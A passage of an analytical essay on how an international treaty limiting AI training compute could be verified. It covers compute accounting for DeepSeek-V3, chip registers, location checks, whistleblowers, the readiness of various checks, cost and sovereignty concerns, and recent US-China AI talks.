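| 989 (16-bit) | 250 billion, including attention | 2.60 million | 2% |

A strict inspector would choose the first row, because DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers on the faster version of the chip. More than half of a true declaration would then look unexplained, so inspectors couldn't treat a gap as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, and only later demand more intrusive checks or penalties.

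Inspectors could partly check a declaration by repeating random stretches of the training run from saved copies of the model and comparing the results. Repeating 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or $53,000 at $2 an hour. The main difficulty is building a computing cluster that both sides trust. Chips also introduce small random differences between runs, which make the results harder to compare, though DeepSeek has described how it made V4's training calculations exactly repeatable.

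If inspectors used similar chips, they could also measure how efficiently the software runs. Suppose they found that V3's utilisation was 23%, give or take two percentage points. They could then assume 25%, the top of that range, instead of 40%. The declared work would explain 2.43 million chip-hours and leave 9% of the hours unexplained. Even at 40% utilisation, those remaining hours would be enough for only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

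That is half the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. V3 would have exceeded that limit.

### Repeated calculations and margins of error

Baker and colleagues describe a second method, which estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. This estimate is hard to compare with a declaration because chips often do the same calculation twice. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If it recalculated all of them, each token would take about 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. V3's chips would then have done 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the declared 3.3 × 10^24, and inspectors who assumed no repetition would be unable to account for a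 quarter of the operations.

A treaty could cap the number of repeated calculations. A full ban would be simpler to check but would make training much less efficient. The method works better for chips that only serve a finished model, because they don't normally repeat calculations this way.

Electricity use is also an imperfect guide to the number of operations, because the electricity used per operation varies with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. Meta noticed that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

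The same percentage error leaves more computation unaccounted for in a larger fleet. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work done by a million H100s in a year, the other 5% would be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. That is 600 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and the four that limit training compute set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. For a fleet of this size, compute accounting with a 5% error could detect a breach of the highest limit but could miss a breach of the lowest.

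Inspectors could get around this by restricting what most chips can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only slow ones to the rest of the data centre. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they would be inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors would then need detailed accounts only for clusters without these restrictions. This approach needs little new technology and no access to anyone's code. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that developers are learning to train over slower connections, so it may not work for long.

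### Looking for clusters that nobody declared

Compute accounting covers only the clusters that inspectors know about. To find others, they need records from someone other than the cluster's owner.

Chip production is a good place to start, because few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered cluster. Existing chips are harder to find, but Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million H100 equivalents to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

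These outside records are weakest for China, which makes many of its own chips. Inspectors would need the production records of Huawei and its suppliers, and would also have to check that those records were complete.

A register of chips also lets inspectors check a random sample. If 1% of the chips a site declared were missing, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This tests only whether the declaration is correct. To test whether it is complete, inspectors would instead pick serial numbers from the manufacturers' sales records and ask where those chips are now.

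Inspectors can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

Sensors could measure a declared cluster's electricity use and copy a sample of the data its chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors would still have to check these records against the declared work.

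Satellites can help find large sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection weakens sharply below the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. They think finding hidden capacity is the part of a treaty most likely to fail. Because hidden sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

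Employees are another source of evidence. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and many of them would probably know about a large violation. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of the development work, which would leave fewer people who could report anything. Fear would also make reporting less likely, so they propose regular private meetings between inspectors and employees. The meetings would include people with nothing to report, so attending one wouldn't identify a whistleblower.

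### How ready are these checks?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Some are usable now, some need only engineering work, and others need research because nobody has built a working version. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. The table gives the ratings for checks that a treaty could use.

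| Check | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Usable now | Established, highly effective, intrusive |
| Trade or shipping records | Usable now | Fairly established, not very effective |
| Checks on customers' identities | Needs engineering | Established, moderately effective |
| Location checks by response time | Needs engineering | New, highly effective, not intrusive |
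| Register of chips | Needs engineering | – |
| Counters inside chips that record operations | Needs research | – |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | – |

The two papers agree fairly well, although Avellar and Grunewald wrote about smugglers and a treaty body might face a government. A smuggler has to deceive a few inspectors, while a government can control the building, the staff and the chip factory. Even smugglers can succeed for a while. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check serial numbers and also test that the equipment works.

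Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could be introduced now, but expect that determined states could get around sensors and chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress. They are especially sceptical of security features built into AI chips, because hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Ansari shares many of these worries but still makes in-chip counters central to a future treaty. He estimates that the most important tools would take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely.

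Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Their institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to present a halt as practical. But much of the disagreement comes from how much access each paper assumes. Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuous physical access to them. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off, which anyone can check without new technology. Ansari's timeline applies to a treaty that lets advanced AI work continue, with much less intrusive checks.

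I think both are right about their own version of the treaty. Governments could have a strict treaty soon or a less intrusive one later. Neither solves the problem of clusters already hidden when the treaty begins.

### Should duties depend on a national total?

A treaty could base a country's duties on its declared national total, or on each registered chip or site. A national total is simpler to negotiate and reveals little about individual companies, but it is very hard to verify because it doesn't identify specific chips or sites for inspectors to check. If a country declared 1.6 million H100e and an outside estimate gave 2 million, inspectors couldn't tell from the difference which building to inspect or even which figure was wrong.

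Inspectors can prove that a register is incomplete by finding a single cluster that isn't on it. A cluster of 5,000 chips would be enough, even though it would be only 0.3% of the country's declared total, far too little to show up in an outside count.

A register would also avoid some arguments about definitions. It would list the number and model of chips at each address, so nobody would have to choose between FP16 and FP8 until they calculated total computing power. It could record each cluster's owner and main user as well, so a cluster in Malaysia that an American company rents to a Chinese developer would appear once, with all three countries named.

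The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, but sets no national quota. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. A higher cut-off would be easier to administer but would leave more computing power outside the register.

The best arrangement is probably to register sites first and calculate the national total from the register. Inspectors could then trace an error in the total to a site and visit it. A treaty could still use the total to decide, for example, how much each country pays towards the inspections.

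### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

The hardest objection to answer about verifying declarations of how chips are used is that the checks could expose developers' secrets. Baker and colleagues' scheme would cover a model's parameters, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. They propose running the checks on a computer that both sides guard. The inspectors would control the machine, and the developer would control what information leaves the room, which might be only "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related technique with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect a capable attacker could break into existing versions.

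The number and location of chips are less sensitive than evidence about training runs. A rival might use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Many of the largest AI sites are also already visible in satellite images. Governments could therefore exchange lists of sites well before they have a safe way to exchange evidence about training runs.

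The cost of verification depends on the method. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s that had insecure hardware would cost $120 billion. Sensors outside the chips would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might require one for every chip. For site visits, recruiting trained staff, who are scarce, and getting them into buildings would be a bigger problem than paying them. Avellar and Grunewald report that the US government has requested $450 million for its export control agency in 2027, and they don't expect that to close the agency's resource gap. An inspectorate with the same budget would cost about $22 a year for each of the world's 20 million H100e, less than 0.1% of the price of an H100.

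The sovereignty objection is strongest against chips that can be switched off remotely. Ansari notes that such chips would give great power to the few countries that produce them, above all the United States. A treaty could require several governments to approve a shutdown, or it could leave the feature out, since counting chips doesn't require the ability to disable them. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor remotely, and it inspects states with their consent.

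Smaller countries would also object to having to open their data centres under rules they couldn't change. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would initially sit on the council that governs the agreement. The council could admit more members, but it wouldn't have to.

### Have the United States and China agreed to exchange data?

China and the United States have made no public commitment to exchange data on chips, data centres or training runs. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the official announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments also promised a dialogue to "exchange views" on the technology's risks and benefits, but this doesn't oblige either of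 them to disclose figures.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own, but that neither side explained how this would work.

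The two governments could use the new dialogue to start with something much smaller than a treaty. Each could give the other a list of its ten largest AI data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. The other side could check part of that list against satellite images before either government had to agree to an inspection.
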